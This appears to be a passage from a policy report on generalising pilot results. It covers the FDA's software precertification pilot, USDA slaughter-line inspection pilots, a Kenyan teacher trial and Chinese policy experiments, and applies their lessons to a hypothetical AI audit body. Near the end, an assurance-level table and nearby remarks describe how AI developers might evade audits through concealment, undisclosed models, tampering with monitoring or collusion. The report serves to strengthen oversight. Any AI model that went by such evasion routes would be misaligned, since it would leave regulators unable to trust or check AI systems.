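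*The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022) describes two kinds of test. In one, staff checked whether a summary of a company appraisal could replace some of the documents for products the agency had already reviewed. In the other, volunteers submitted new products for normal review, and the FDA compared its decision with a mock application based on the appraisal and a shorter review. The mock application did not affect whether the product reached the market.

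In the first kind of test, reviewers could work with a detailed report. They could also work with a one-line statement that the company was precertified, as long as nobody expected them to look further. Medium-length summaries left reviewers with more questions than answers, especially those who had not taken part in an appraisal.

The second kind ran into two problems under existing law. The FDA could formally apply the new approach only through De Novo, a route for new types of device, and the nine companies in the pilot had too few of those for the agency to learn much. Any special rules it wrote for a product in the pilot would also have applied to every equivalent product, including those of companies outside the pilot.

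The FDA also couldn't make participants supply more information than the law already required. Participants volunteered a lot of extra information, but the agency struggled to combine it into a method it could repeat across companies. It identified 250 indicators and metrics from the companies and other sources, and sorted the common ones into nine groups, including complaints, defects and security.

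The FDA caused one of the problems itself by starting the appraisals without fixed criteria, because it didn't want to restrict their design too early. This is reasonable when nobody knows yet what to measure, but the results were not specific enough to support a regulatory decision. The FDA concluded that it would have to define the criteria in advance if it ever used appraisals routinely. It could have spent the first year exploring and then fixed the criteria for the remaining four years.

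In September 2022 the FDA ended its precertification pilot, concluding that the approach was not practical under its existing powers and that a new system would require Congress to change the law. The pilot supports the first conclusion well, since the agency ran into the legal obstacles itself. It is much weaker evidence that precertification would work under a better law. The final report doesn't include how often the mock reviews and the real ones led to the same decision, a figure the comparison should have produced.

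The pilot also could not show whether an appraisal would catch a bad company, because the companies had competed to join a programme about excellence and the FDA had no company with known serious faults to test the appraisal on. FDA staff did see differences in how well the companies used their own data to improve.

The agency learned that data on whether a company's processes worked over time were more useful than its written procedures. It also found that appraising a company could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products. Auditors who assess whole AI companies will probably find the same, because a developer with excellent procedures can still release a dangerous model.

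### Fifteen years of pilot inspections in slaughterhouses

The US Department of Agriculture had the opposite experience. Its pilot had serious flaws, but the new system went ahead.

Traditionally, federal inspectors stand along the slaughter line and examine every carcass. On a typical chicken line in 2001, three inspectors examined 91 birds a minute between them. The HACCP-based inspection models project, which began in 1998, gave most of the sorting to plant employees. (HACCP, or hazard analysis and critical control point, is a method in which a company finds the steps where contamination is likely and controls them.) One federal inspector remained at the end of the line, and another moved around the plant and checked 80 carcasses per line per shift.

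The original design had no inspector at a fixed place on the line. The inspectors' union sued, and in June 2000 an appeals court ruled that plant employees could not legally take over carcass inspection. The department put an inspector back on each line, so its contractor, the Research Triangle Institute, had to collect a new set of data.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, first reviewed the project in *Food Safety* (2001). Sixteen chicken plants had volunteered for the first measurements, under the old system, but five then left, so only 11 had data from before and after the change. The pilot had no control group because officials thought it unfair to keep volunteers out of the new system. The GAO pointed out that the five plants that left could have served as one. Two large plants had offered to run half of their lines under each system,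 which would have been a good experiment. The department refused because it thought two systems in one plant would be too difficult to manage, and both plants withdrew.

Most of the participating plants had also installed new brushes, washes or antimicrobial rinses. If their chickens became cleaner, nobody could tell whether the new inspections or these additions were the cause. The department replied that it was testing the whole system, including any changes the plants made, but it had not recorded what those changes were or what effect they had.

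The measurements also depended on who made them. The department set seven standards for visible defects (two for safety and five for quality). The contractor found that 3 of 11 plants met at least six of the standards under the new system, while the department's own inspectors found that 7 of 10 did. In the GAO's survey, 71% of inspectors and veterinarians thought that the new system was as safe as the old one or somewhat safer. They may well have been right, but they were not neutral, since most of the inspectors at the pilot plants had received promotions.

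The new system looked worse on one measure, because inspectors recorded many more violations of the rule against faecal contamination after the change, including 469 in ten months at one plant. The department said inspectors now had more time and checked four times as many carcasses. That could explain a fourfold increase, but at one plant recorded violations rose more than twentyfold. An AI audit body could face the same uncertainty if developers reported more incidents after their first audit, since they might be having more incidents or just noticing more.

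The pilot was still running in July 2013, in 19 chicken, 5 turkey and 5 pig plants. By then the department had proposed a new poultry inspection system based partly on it. GAO's *Food Safety* (2013) found that the department had still not evaluated the pilot thoroughly, although it had promised to do so at the start.

The department's main evaluation, from 2011, did have a comparison group. It compared 20 pilot plants with 64 similar ones and concluded that the new system was at least as safe. The GAO had several objections:

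- The department had more than ten years of data on how pilot plants met their standards but analysed only two periods of about two years each. The rest was on paper forms at the plants, and officials considered it too much work to compile.
- The figures for salmonella came from routine sampling that nobody had designed for a comparison. The set of plants changed from year to year, and officials could not say how many were in each year's figures. Pilot plants had significantly less salmonella from 2006 to 2008, but not in the last two years.
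- There was no evaluation report on turkeys, because five plants were too few. Officials applied the chicken results to turkeys instead, although inspectors test the two birds for bacteria in different ways.
- To estimate what the new system would cost, the department took a 2001 survey answered by 12 chicken plants and applied it to 335 chicken and turkey plants in 2012. It did not tell the public about this.

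The GAO still thought risk-based inspection was a step in the right direction. It recommended that the department disclose the weaknesses in its data and collect better data on pigs, for which the pilot was still running.

The department accepted both recommendations but defended the pilot. It said that an outside review in 2002 had found its method of comparing safety data valid, and that its risk assessment had used salmonella data from 65 turkey plants as well as data from the pilot. The GAO had described the pilot's purpose as using inspectors more effectively. The department objected, saying its thinking had since moved towards public health. The GAO replied that officials had been unable to produce a document defining the purpose. The choice of purpose affects the evaluation, because a pilot that saves inspectors' time without making food safer would meet the original aim but not the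 later one.

In public, officials were more confident. Almanza, who ran the department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), wrote that the new system would prevent at least 5,000 illnesses a year. He added that faecal material appeared about half as often in pilot plants and that their salmonella rate was 20% lower, according to Government Executive's *USDA* (2013). A statement in Food Safety News' *Full Disclosure* denied that the GAO had discredited the proposal. Elisabeth Hagen, the under secretary for food safety, said that the rule rested on more than the pilot and that the GAO had not asked her to withdraw it (The Hagstrom Report's *USDA will not withdraw poultry rule despite GAO criticism*). Both of Hagen's points were true, but neither answers the objection that the salmonella difference had faded and could have had another cause.

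FSIS's *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014) opened the new system to all plants that slaughter young chickens or turkeys. Adopting it was optional, and the agency dropped its plan to abolish three of the older systems. After public concern, the agency also kept the existing limit of 140 chickens a minute instead of adopting the pilot's top speed of 175, as Agri-Pulse's *USDA issues poultry inspection rule* (2014) reports. However, FSIS gave 20 plants from the pilot waivers to continue at up to 175, because it judged from the pilot data that they could do so safely.

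In February 2026 the department proposed to let all chicken plants in the new system run at 175 birds a minute. Turkey plants could go from 55 to 60, and pig plants under a similar modern system could set their own speeds (Food Engineering's *USDA Considers Proposals to Update Line Speed Rules* (2026)). The department announced that permanent rules would replace "a patchwork of waivers, pilots, and temporary measures" (Tulsa Today's *USDA Action To Lower Food Costs* (2026)).

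Much of the opposition concerns injuries to workers on the line, which the pilot's standards did not cover. The standards dealt only with the condition of the carcasses and with bacteria. According to The New Lede's *USDA seeks higher slaughterhouse line speeds*, a union official accused the department of ignoring its own later studies of workers. The poultry study found that 81% of the workers it evaluated were at high risk of muscle and joint disorders, and that the risk was greater for those who handled more birds per minute. Critics had raised the same worry about the pilot plants by 2013, when the department could still have measured injuries there and at the 64 comparison plants.

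## Judging what carries over to other developers, countries and times

The Department of Agriculture applied results from chicken plants to turkey plants because it had too few turkey plants to study. Similarly, the invented audit body knows how its auditors performed at ten developers that volunteered, but it has to make a decision about 40 developers. Most of the 40 are small, some are probably unwilling, and all will keep releasing new models.

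### What usually carries over

A pilot produces forms, cost figures, detection rates and other outputs, some of which hold up better in new settings than others. The table ranks them roughly from most to least portable.

| Output of the pilot | Does it carry over? | Basis for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Forms and written procedures | Usually, after some rewording | Mostly judgement; they are cheap to copy, but few people have tested the copies |
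| Definitions | Usually within one legal system, less reliably abroad | Some evidence from international questionnaires and comparisons of law |
| Hours and costs | After adjustment | Arithmetic, plus an assumption about what drives the hours |
| Detection rates | Sometimes, after adjustment | Theory; little direct evidence on audits |
| Cooperation | Often not | Good evidence that volunteers differ from others, though little of it concerns AI |
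| Deterrence | Often not | Mostly judgement, because pilots rarely impose real penalties |
| Size of the effect on behaviour | Often not | Strong evidence from other fields |

Planting defects and counting how many the auditors find should work at almost any developer that agrees to it. A procedure for ordering a developer to hand over records carries over less easily, because it depends on who has the legal authority to sign the order. Definitions can also cause trouble, as the OECD found when companies asked it to explain the terms in its questionnaire.

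Estimates of audit time need to account for developers' reluctance as well as the number of large and small developers. The plan for 8,000 hours assumes that every small audit takes 150 hours. If half of the 32 small developers are reluctant and each of their audits takes 50% longer, the audit body will need another 1,200 hours. The extra time is a guess, but the audit body can check it against its audits of the first few reluctant developers and adjust its budget.

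### Support factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses the idea of support factors to explain why a policy can work in one place and fail in another. Support factors are the local conditions a policy needs in order to work, as a match needs oxygen to light. A successful trial shows that the policy worked where those conditions were present, but it usually doesn't identify them. Predicting success somewhere else requires reasons to think that the policy can work in the same way there and that the new place has the support factors too.

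An audit might make a developer safer only if the developer has complete logs, an engineer who can explain them, a manager with the authority to fix problems, and some reason to fear a bad report. If 80% of small developers meet each condition, independently of the others, only about 41% meet all four (0.8⁴). The true share would probably be higher, since well-run companies tend to meet several at once. But a pilot whose volunteers all met the four conditions could still greatly overstate what audits achieve elsewhere.

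The overseer may also lack a support factor. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested this by having two organisations run the same programme. Earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts. In theory, these teachers had to perform well to keep their jobs. The Kenyan government wanted to hire such teachers nationwide.

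The researchers chose 192 state primary schools across all eight provinces. They randomly assigned 64 to get a contract teacher managed by the charity World Vision Kenya, 64 to get one managed by the government, and 64 to get none. The two groups of teachers had identical contracts. After the 17-month programme, pupils in schools with a charity-managed teacher scored about 0.18 standard deviations higher in English and maths than pupils in schools without a contract teacher. In schools with a government-managed teacher, the difference was only 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero.

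This contrast depends on a statistical adjustment. The government's schools happened to have better test scores at the start. Without the adjustment, the effects were 0.15 and 0.12, a gap that chance could easily explain. The researchers checked the lottery and the test data, found no serious fault, and preferred the adjusted figures. That seems reasonable, but the evidence that the government did worse is weaker than the comparison of 0.18 with 0.02 suggests.

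Management probably explains part of the difference. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, teachers hired by the charity were present in class 73% of the time, compared with 63% for the government's. The charity's teachers were paid two months late on average, compared with three months for the government's, and more of their schools received a monitoring visit. Late pay was associated with significantly smaller gains in test scores, but the lack of a monitoring visit was not.

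Politics may also have mattered. In October 2010, four months after the pilot began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Teachers in the government's part of the trial were more likely than those in the charity's part to identify with the union, and less likely to believe that their contracts depended on performance. Bold and colleagues consider these explanations more tentative than the test results. They also found that the best version of the programme combined higher pay with training for school committees, but the groups that tested each version were small. The government did not adopt the most successful versions in its national programme.

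AI oversight could run into the same problem, since non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research run many of the current pilots. If a government agency later takes over their procedures, it may hire more slowly, pay less and take longer to answer questions. A law that covers every developer would also give the industry a stronger reason to fight the audits than a pilot with ten volunteers does. The invented audit body can test whether the change from non-profit to agency affects the results. If a specialist non-profit runs the pilot but an agency will run the full programme, the organisers could randomly assign five of the ten audits to the agency.

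### Reweighting the detection rate

Some differences between a pilot and the wider population are easier to correct. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use the example of a medical trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall effect there may be different. If the effect within each age group is the same in both cities, one can calculate the result for New York without a new trial:

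P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

For the invented audits, the symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the intervention, an audit under the pilot's procedure. The "do" means that someone carries out the audit on purpose, as opposed to observing developers that already had one.
- *y* is the outcome, which here is that the auditors find a planted defect.
- *z* is a characteristic that may affect the outcome, in this case whether the developer is large or small.
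- P is a probability in the pilot, and P\* is a probability among all 40 developers. The vertical bar means "given".
- Σ_z means adding up the results for every value of *z*.

The formula takes the detection rate for each size of developer and weights it by that size's share of the whole population. The pilot's rates were 80% at large developers and 50% at small ones, and only 20% of all 40 developers are large:

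0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.56

So the audit body should expect its staff to find about 56% of such defects, or 112 of the 200 it would plant in a full round of audits. This estimate is less precise than the pilot's overall rate of 68%, because the 20 defects at small developers now carry 80% of the weight. Its 95% interval is roughly 38–74%.

The calculation is right only if small developers outside the pilot resemble the four inside it. It can also fail if size is only correlated with whatever affects the result. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this by replacing age with language skills, which partly reflect people's age but do not affect how they respond to the treatment. Suppose language skills differ between New York and Los Angeles. If people in both cities are the same age but New Yorkers learn the language earlier, the original result applies unchanged and reweighting would introduce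 an error. If the cities differ in age, some reweighting is necessary. Data on language skills alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

In the audits, the difference between large and small developers might be due to record-keeping rather than size. Suppose auditors find 80% of defects at developers that keep central logs and 20% at those that don't. If all six large volunteers and two of the four small ones keep such logs, the detection rates would be exactly 80% for the large volunteers and 50% for the small ones. But if only 8 of the 32 small developers keep central logs, the detection rate at small developers would be 35%, and the overall rate would be 44%. Reweighting by size alone would still give 56%. To avoid this error, the audit body could ask all 40 developers how they keep their logs, which costs much less than auditing them.

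Pearl and Bareinboim propose drawing a diagram before doing any calculation. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a square marks each variable that may work differently in the new population. If log-keeping has a square, the audit body can count how many developers there keep logs and reweight the pilot's results to match. A square on detection is a bigger problem, because staff at unwilling companies may mislead the auditors. Data on logs cannot correct for that, so the audit body would have to try some audits at those companies. Leaving out a square assumes that nothing important differs at that point, and if every variable has a square, nothing from the pilot carries over.

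The diagram also makes it harder for a pilot report to give only a general warning. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers like to list threats to their conclusions, which looks prudent, but prefer to keep their assumptions private because explicit assumptions attract criticism. A warning that results may differ elsewhere doesn't help a minister much, whereas critics can check a stated assumption, such as that detection depends on logs and not on willingness.

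### Reluctant developers and the worst case

The audit body has no data on reluctant developers, but it can calculate how much they would matter. If half of the small developers are reluctant, they make up 16 of the 40. Suppose auditors find only 30% of the defects there:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.48

A rate of 48% would fail the test plan's standard. The overall rate falls below 50% whenever detection at reluctant developers is below 35%. People may disagree about whether 30% is realistic for those developers, but the result changes only if the figure is at least 35%.

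It is also possible to make no assumption at all about the 30 developers outside the pilot. The auditors might find none of the defects there, or all of them:

lowest possible rate = 0.25 × 0.68 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.17

highest possible rate = 0.25 × 0.68 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.92

This range of 17% to 92% assumes that the pilot's 68% is exact for its own participants. It is too wide for most decisions, but narrowing it requires further assumptions or more data. The 28 small developers that did not take part account for 70 of the range's 75 percentage points, and the two large developers that did not take part account for the other 5.

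Modest assumptions narrow the range considerably. If the auditors would find between 60% and 90% of the defects at the two large developers, and between 20% and 60% at the 28 small ones, the overall rate lies between 34% and about 64%. The audit body could estimate the rate at small developers directly by auditing ten of the 28, chosen by lot, which would take about 1,500 hours. It would need the power to audit those that refuse, or the reluctant developers would again be missing.

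### Richer sites and extra effort in China

Governments that know about these problems still run unrepresentative pilots. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, studied 633 policy experiments that China's central government started or endorsed between 1980 and 2020. The government usually tries a policy in a few places before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. The commission that coordinates many of these trials says the places should be fairly representative.

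In 81% of the experiments, the chosen places were richer on average than those left out. This bias was slightly larger for simple policies than for complex ones, which suggests that richer places weren't chosen mainly for their ability to carry out complicated policies. Places that volunteered were less representative than those the central government assigned.

Career incentives seem to explain part of the pattern. Local politicians who took part in a successful experiment were 22% more likely to be promoted, and places joined more experiments when their leaders had more to gain. Personal connections mattered too. When someone who had once worked in a province became a minister, the ministry assigned about 29% more experiments to that province.

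Local governments also tried harder during a trial. Each additional experiment was associated with about 5% more local spending in the relevant area, such as agriculture or infrastructure. When a policy became national, Wang and Yang found no such increase in places that had not taken part in the trial. A policy could therefore look good in a trial partly because of extra spending that most of the country would not match.

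The central government did not fully correct for this. When trial sites received unexpected income from land sales, the policy they were testing became more likely to go national, although the income had nothing to do with the policy's merits. After a national roll-out, places that resembled the trial sites benefited more than others. These conclusions remain in the published version of the study (Wang and Yang, 2025).

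AI companies don't promote staff the way the Chinese Communist Party does, so the size of these effects won't carry over. But a safety team that wants its company to look good might give a pilot its best engineers and then leave later audits to whoever is free. The invented audit body should record how many hours each developer spends answering its questions. If large developers spend 200 hours in the pilot and only 80 in the first routine audits, the pilot's detection rate no longer applies, even if the auditors work as before.

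### How much results vary from place to place

Kenya is one case, and China has an unusual political system. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) compared the results of many evaluations of development programmes and found large differences between places. It also found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after adjusting for sample size. The second finding makes it less likely that the Kenyan result was a fluke.

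According to Collins in *Generalisability*, using one study of a programme to predict the result of another study of a similar programme gets the direction of the effect right about 61% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. A simple prediction of the effect's size is typically wrong by about 249%. These figures are a reason for caution about claims that audits will make developers safer by a certain amount. They apply less directly to detection rates, which can't be negative or exceed 100%.

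Vivalt recommends describing such variation with τ² (tau squared), which measures how much the true effects differ between settings, excluding differences caused by each study's limited sample. Estimating it requires data from more than one setting, so a single pilot is not enough. Suppose audit bodies in many countries find 60% of planted defects on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between countries (τ = 0.1). If the rates follow a bell curve, about 95% of countries will have a rate between 40% and 80%. Planting a million defects in every country would not narrow that range, because more data from each country does not reduce the differences between countries.

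Knowing more about the settings helps. Vivalt found that accounting for study characteristics appreciably reduced the unexplained variation. This supports adjustments such as reweighting by size or log-keeping, though it doesn't show that they remove the whole problem.

According to *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, an online commentary on her results, Vivalt sees little alternative to collecting this kind of evidence. The commentary leans towards general knowledge and everyday experience, but accepts that these may not apply in new places either. An audit body has less need to choose between the two, because it can carry out a few audits in each new setting and use the earlier pilot to decide what to measure there.

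### From frontier companies to other developers

The best-known AI pilots involve a few large companies that agreed to take part, such as the four in METR's company assessments. These companies have safety teams, internal monitoring and staff who can answer an outsider's questions. A start-up with 15 employees might have none of these. If its only infrastructure engineer is busy with a release, auditors may wait weeks for an explanation that a large company could provide in a day.

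An evaluator can test a finished open-weight model without the developer's cooperation, because anyone can download it. The evaluator can also repeat a test as often as it likes without asking for more access. METR lists 15 evaluation reports on its website, and it prepared 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, and neither company was involved.

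An audit body that can only test from outside cannot interview staff, read monitoring records or examine models that the developer uses only internally. It also can't plant defects in the developer's files without inside help. The pilot's detection rate therefore doesn't apply to tests from outside, even as a rough estimate. In the formula, *x* would no longer be the same intervention, and reweighting for differences between developers doesn't correct for differences between audits. If 8 of the 40 developers allow only tests from outside, the audit body should report a detection rate for the other 32 and say separately what it was able to test at the 8.

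If an audit finds a problem after release, a company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw the model or add a safeguard, but a developer can't take back a model that other people have downloaded. A pilot in which companies fixed most problems after release would therefore reveal little about open-weight developers, for whom an audit before release matters much more.

### Countries with other legal powers

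A foreign developer may ignore a regulator that has no authority over it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Britain. None is home to a frontier developer by the paper's definition, so they all have to govern models built elsewhere.

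The survey covers four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses and monitoring for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions are binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to have it evaluated. Almost none of the evaluation bodies can act on what they find. Schwab and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". This conclusion fits the ranking of forms above deterrence.

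An audit procedure might therefore fit another country's documents well and still achieve little there. Japan and Kenya, for example, have provisions in all four areas but no binding law in any of them. A new audit body might also have to negotiate for risk assessments that the pilot's auditors received automatically, because fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the result with a named authority.

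Jurisdictions define similar terms in different ways. Seventeen of the jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or a related term. In 15 of these, a model is covered if it matches a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Only the EU and South Korea also use a capability threshold and let an authority designate particular models. If the invented audit body's list of 40 developers was based on a capability threshold, a country that relies on a description could have a different list, which would change the shares used for reweighting.

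Giving auditors weaker powers lowers the detection rate in the same way as a contract that lets developers withhold files. If the pilot's auditors could see every file but auditors in another country see only 60%, the expected detection rate falls from 56% to about 34% (0.6 × 0.56). The rate would fall further if developers withheld the files with the most serious problems.

People disagree about whether strict rules in one place will improve safety elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite the argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere but prepare thorough safety documents only for Europe, because a second set of documents costs little. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would be expensive. If both are right, audit findings about a model's behaviour should carry over to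 other countries where the company offers the same version, but findings about the company's openness with regulators should carry over much less.

The researchers chose the survey's jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages don't describe the world as a whole. They left out the United States and China, and recorded rules as they stood on 30 July 2026. They based their categories partly on EU law, which makes the EU's coverage look more complete. Above all, they studied only the powers that regulators have in law. A regulator that can't issue fines may still get good cooperation from companies that want government contracts, and one with strong powers may have no staff to use them.

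### Later models

Pilot results also go out of date. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider the resulting time-horizon figures robust. A regulator that had tied a legal duty to the time horizon after a successful pilot would have had no reliable figure for that model.

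Tests become less informative when models pass nearly all of them. Suppose a pilot uses 20 tasks, and the current model completes 8 while the next completes all 20. That perfect score is consistent with any true success rate above about 86%. If a third model also completes all 20 tasks, the auditors cannot tell whether it is more capable than the second. They need harder tasks, and the pass mark from the old set may not suit the new one.

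A measure can also stop working because people start to aim at it. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a trial that finds cholesterol predicts heart disease well. Companies then start selling products that lower cholesterol, which changes levels in the population, so the old trial's average no longer predicts how well a treatment works. In the invented pilot, lapses in 20 safety procedures served as a sign of how careful a developer was. Once developers know the list, they may follow those 20 procedures and neglect others. The audit body could keep ten of the procedures, replace the other ten each year, and see whether developers do much worse on the new ones.

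Each measure should therefore have an expiry condition as well as a pass mark. A set of technical tasks might expire after six months or when any model completes 90% of them, whichever comes first. The 400-hour estimate for a large audit might expire when the volume of records doubles, which could happen quickly if AI agents write most of them. These limits are judgements, because the AI pilots are too recent to show how long their results last.

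### A checklist for a transfer claim

Anyone who claims that a pilot's result will hold elsewhere should be able to answer these questions:

1. What exactly did the pilot measure, and how precisely?
2. Which developers, countries and dates does the claim cover?
3. Will the new auditors have the same access, training and legal powers?
4. Which support factors did the pilot's participants have, and has anyone checked for them in the new setting?
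5. Which differences does the estimate adjust for, and do they affect the result or merely go along with something that does?
6. How much extra effort did auditors and developers make during the pilot, and will it continue?
7. What is the estimate if many of the new participants are reluctant, and what is it with no assumption about them?
8. When does the claim expire, and what result would show that it was wrong?

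For the invented pilot, the audit body could claim that auditors with the same training and access will find about 56% of planted defects across all 40 developers during the next 12 months. It would state that this figure assumes the other small developers resemble the four volunteers, and that it falls to 48% if half of the small developers are reluctant and auditors find 30% of the planted defects at those developers.

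The audit body could test the claim on the first ten small developers it audits after the pilot, choosing them by lot from the 28 that did not take part. If the true detection rate there is 50%, the auditors have about a 3% chance of finding 18 or fewer of the 50 planted defects, so a count that low would be good evidence against the claim. But if reluctance has reduced the rate to 40%, they would still find more than 18 about two-thirds of the time. The audit body should therefore keep planting and counting defects after the first ten audits, even if the early results look fine.

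## Deciding whether to expand, revise or stop

The audit body now has a count of 34 of 50 defects from ten volunteers and an estimate of about 56% for all 40 developers. Someone still has to use these results to decide whether to expand, revise or stop the pilot. A stage gate sets in advance who makes that decision, the criteria, the deadline, and what happens if the deadline passes without a decision.

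### Who decides, and what if nobody does

The audit body's staff are badly placed to decide whether to expand, revise or stop the pilot because their jobs depend on the outcome, and the developers have an interest in it too. The hypothetical scheme could keep assessment separate from decision, as McCray and colleagues' five examples of planned adaptation did. The pilot would end in December, an outside evaluator would publish the results by the end of February, and a minister would decide by 31 March and give reasons.

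Ministers miss deadlines, so the gate also needs a default for when no decision is made in time. In the earlier calculation of whether to run a pilot, rolling out the design is worth 55 units on average if it passes and loses 51 if it fails. (Both figures exclude the cost of the pilot, which the government has already paid.) Stopping by default after a good result therefore wastes about as much as expanding by default after a bad one. But a minister will usually want to announce a good result and may be tempted to ignore a bad one. Missed deadlines will therefore probably follow bad results more often, which makes stopping the better default.

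The pilot needn't end abruptly. The volunteers' audits could continue for six months before ending, with no new entrants, so that the trained staff don't leave if the decision comes slightly late.

### A gate for the invented audit body

| Criterion | Expand | Revise | Stop or pause | Pilot's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded defects found, out of 50 | 35 or more, including at least 12 of 20 at small developers | 25–34, or under 12 at small developers | Under 25 | 34, including 10 at small developers |
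| Leaks of confidential information | None | One, with a cause the audit body can fix | Two or more | None |
| Average hours per audit | Up to 480 (large) and 180 (small) | In between | Over 600 (large) or 225 (small) | 400 and 150 |
| Auditors' hours in the coming year | Enough for all 40 developers | At least half of that; stagger entry | Less than half; hire first | 4,000 of 8,000 |

The thresholds for detection and cost come from the test plan. The leak threshold is useful mainly as a reason to stop, because ten audits without a leak are still compatible with a leak rate of up to 26%. A serious leak should halt the audits on the day someone discovers it, without waiting for March.

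The audit body should expand fully only if the result in every row allows it, because if the minister averaged the four rows, cheap audits could make up for missed defects. Under this rule, the pilot's result is "revise", mostly because of the small developers.

The minister could still expand to the large developers, where the auditors found 24 of 30 defects. The test plan set no separate mark for large developers, so she would be adding a criterion after seeing the result. That seems defensible if she admits it. The 95% interval for large developers, after allowing for the correlation within audits, starts at about 56%, which is above the plan's failure line of 50%. Only two large developers were outside the pilot, so a mistake would affect few companies.

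The auditors need a better method for small developers and another test. They could try the method on ten randomly chosen small developers from the 28 that did not take part, using 50 new defects. The mark would stay at 60%, which is 30 out of 50 instead of 12 out of 20. If the defects are independent of one another, auditors who find half of them on average would have about a 10% chance of reaching the mark, and auditors who find 70% would have about a 95% chance.

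### Hours and staff

A full round of audits needs 8,000 hours, not the 12,000 that the pilot's average suggested. A government that believed the higher figure might hire four more auditors than it needed or give up on a roll-out it could afford.

At first, the audit body cannot supply even the 8,000 hours that a full round requires. It now has four auditors, each with about 1,000 hours a year for audits, or about 4,000 in total. The two people who carried out the pilot managed 1,500 hours each, but experienced auditors will now also have to train recruits and defend findings. Auditing the two remaining large developers and running the second test at ten small ones would take 2,300 hours, leaving enough for four repeat audits of large developers.

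If the new method passes, the audit body can use the staggered entry described earlier, which brings 2,000 hours of new work every six months. Four auditors can just keep up for the first year, but in month 13 the first cohort is due for its second annual audit. The second year needs eight auditors to cover 4,000 hours for new entrants and 4,000 for repeat audits. If recruits need six months of training, the audit body has to hire them by month 7, when it has results from only one cohort, so the hiring decision needs a separate, earlier review.

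Auditing small developers every two years would reduce the yearly work to 5,600 hours, which six auditors could do. But if the earlier guess about reluctant developers is right, they would add 1,200 hours to a full round.

### Which developers to add first

If danger increases with developer size, an audit body that starts with the largest developers will cover most of it quickly. But annual audits of eight large developers take 3,200 hours, which leaves four auditors time for only five small audits a year. Unless the staff grows, the last small developer would wait more than six years for an audit.

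Ordering by risk is better in principle, since a small company can build a dangerous model, but the audit body would have to know the risks before it has audited anyone. Laws often rely on computing power and money instead, which are easier to measure. Revenue is a good indicator of whether a company can afford an audit, but a much weaker one of whether it needs one. As a compromise, the audit body could ask all 40 developers what their models can do and who uses them, then use the answers to choose a few small developers to audit first.

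The audit body could also audit every developer briefly at first and in more depth later. This would quickly reveal which developers lack usable logs, but it increases the risk of false assurance, because readers may not distinguish a clean result after 30 hours from one after 400.

Going from voluntary to compulsory audits is often the easiest route politically, but it is the hardest to learn from because it changes the participants and their incentives at the same time. If the audit body started auditing reluctant developers, introduced fines and adopted a deeper audit in the same month, and the detection rate fell to 40%, it couldn't tell which change was responsible. It would do better to make the existing audit compulsory first and deepen it a year later.

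### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, a scale that describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The scale would let readers see how audits differ in depth.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed models |
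| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to internals; logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, decisions and relevant staff | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
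| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are loose guesses. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

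Both of the top levels require some way to deal with models that a company leaves off its list. Possible remedies include accounting for all of the company's computing power and paying rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues also mention cryptographic methods that could prove a claim about a system without revealing the system, though these are not yet efficient enough for frontier models.

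One proposal is for leading companies to start piloting level 3 now, and level 4 later, before anyone urgently needs them. The early pilots could rely on heavily vetted staff while engineers test the new technology in realistic conditions. The case for starting early is strong, because a government that suddenly needed to verify an agreement with a rival state could not develop level 4 in a few weeks. Immature methods could make a pilot fail, but a failure among volunteers would at least show what to fix.

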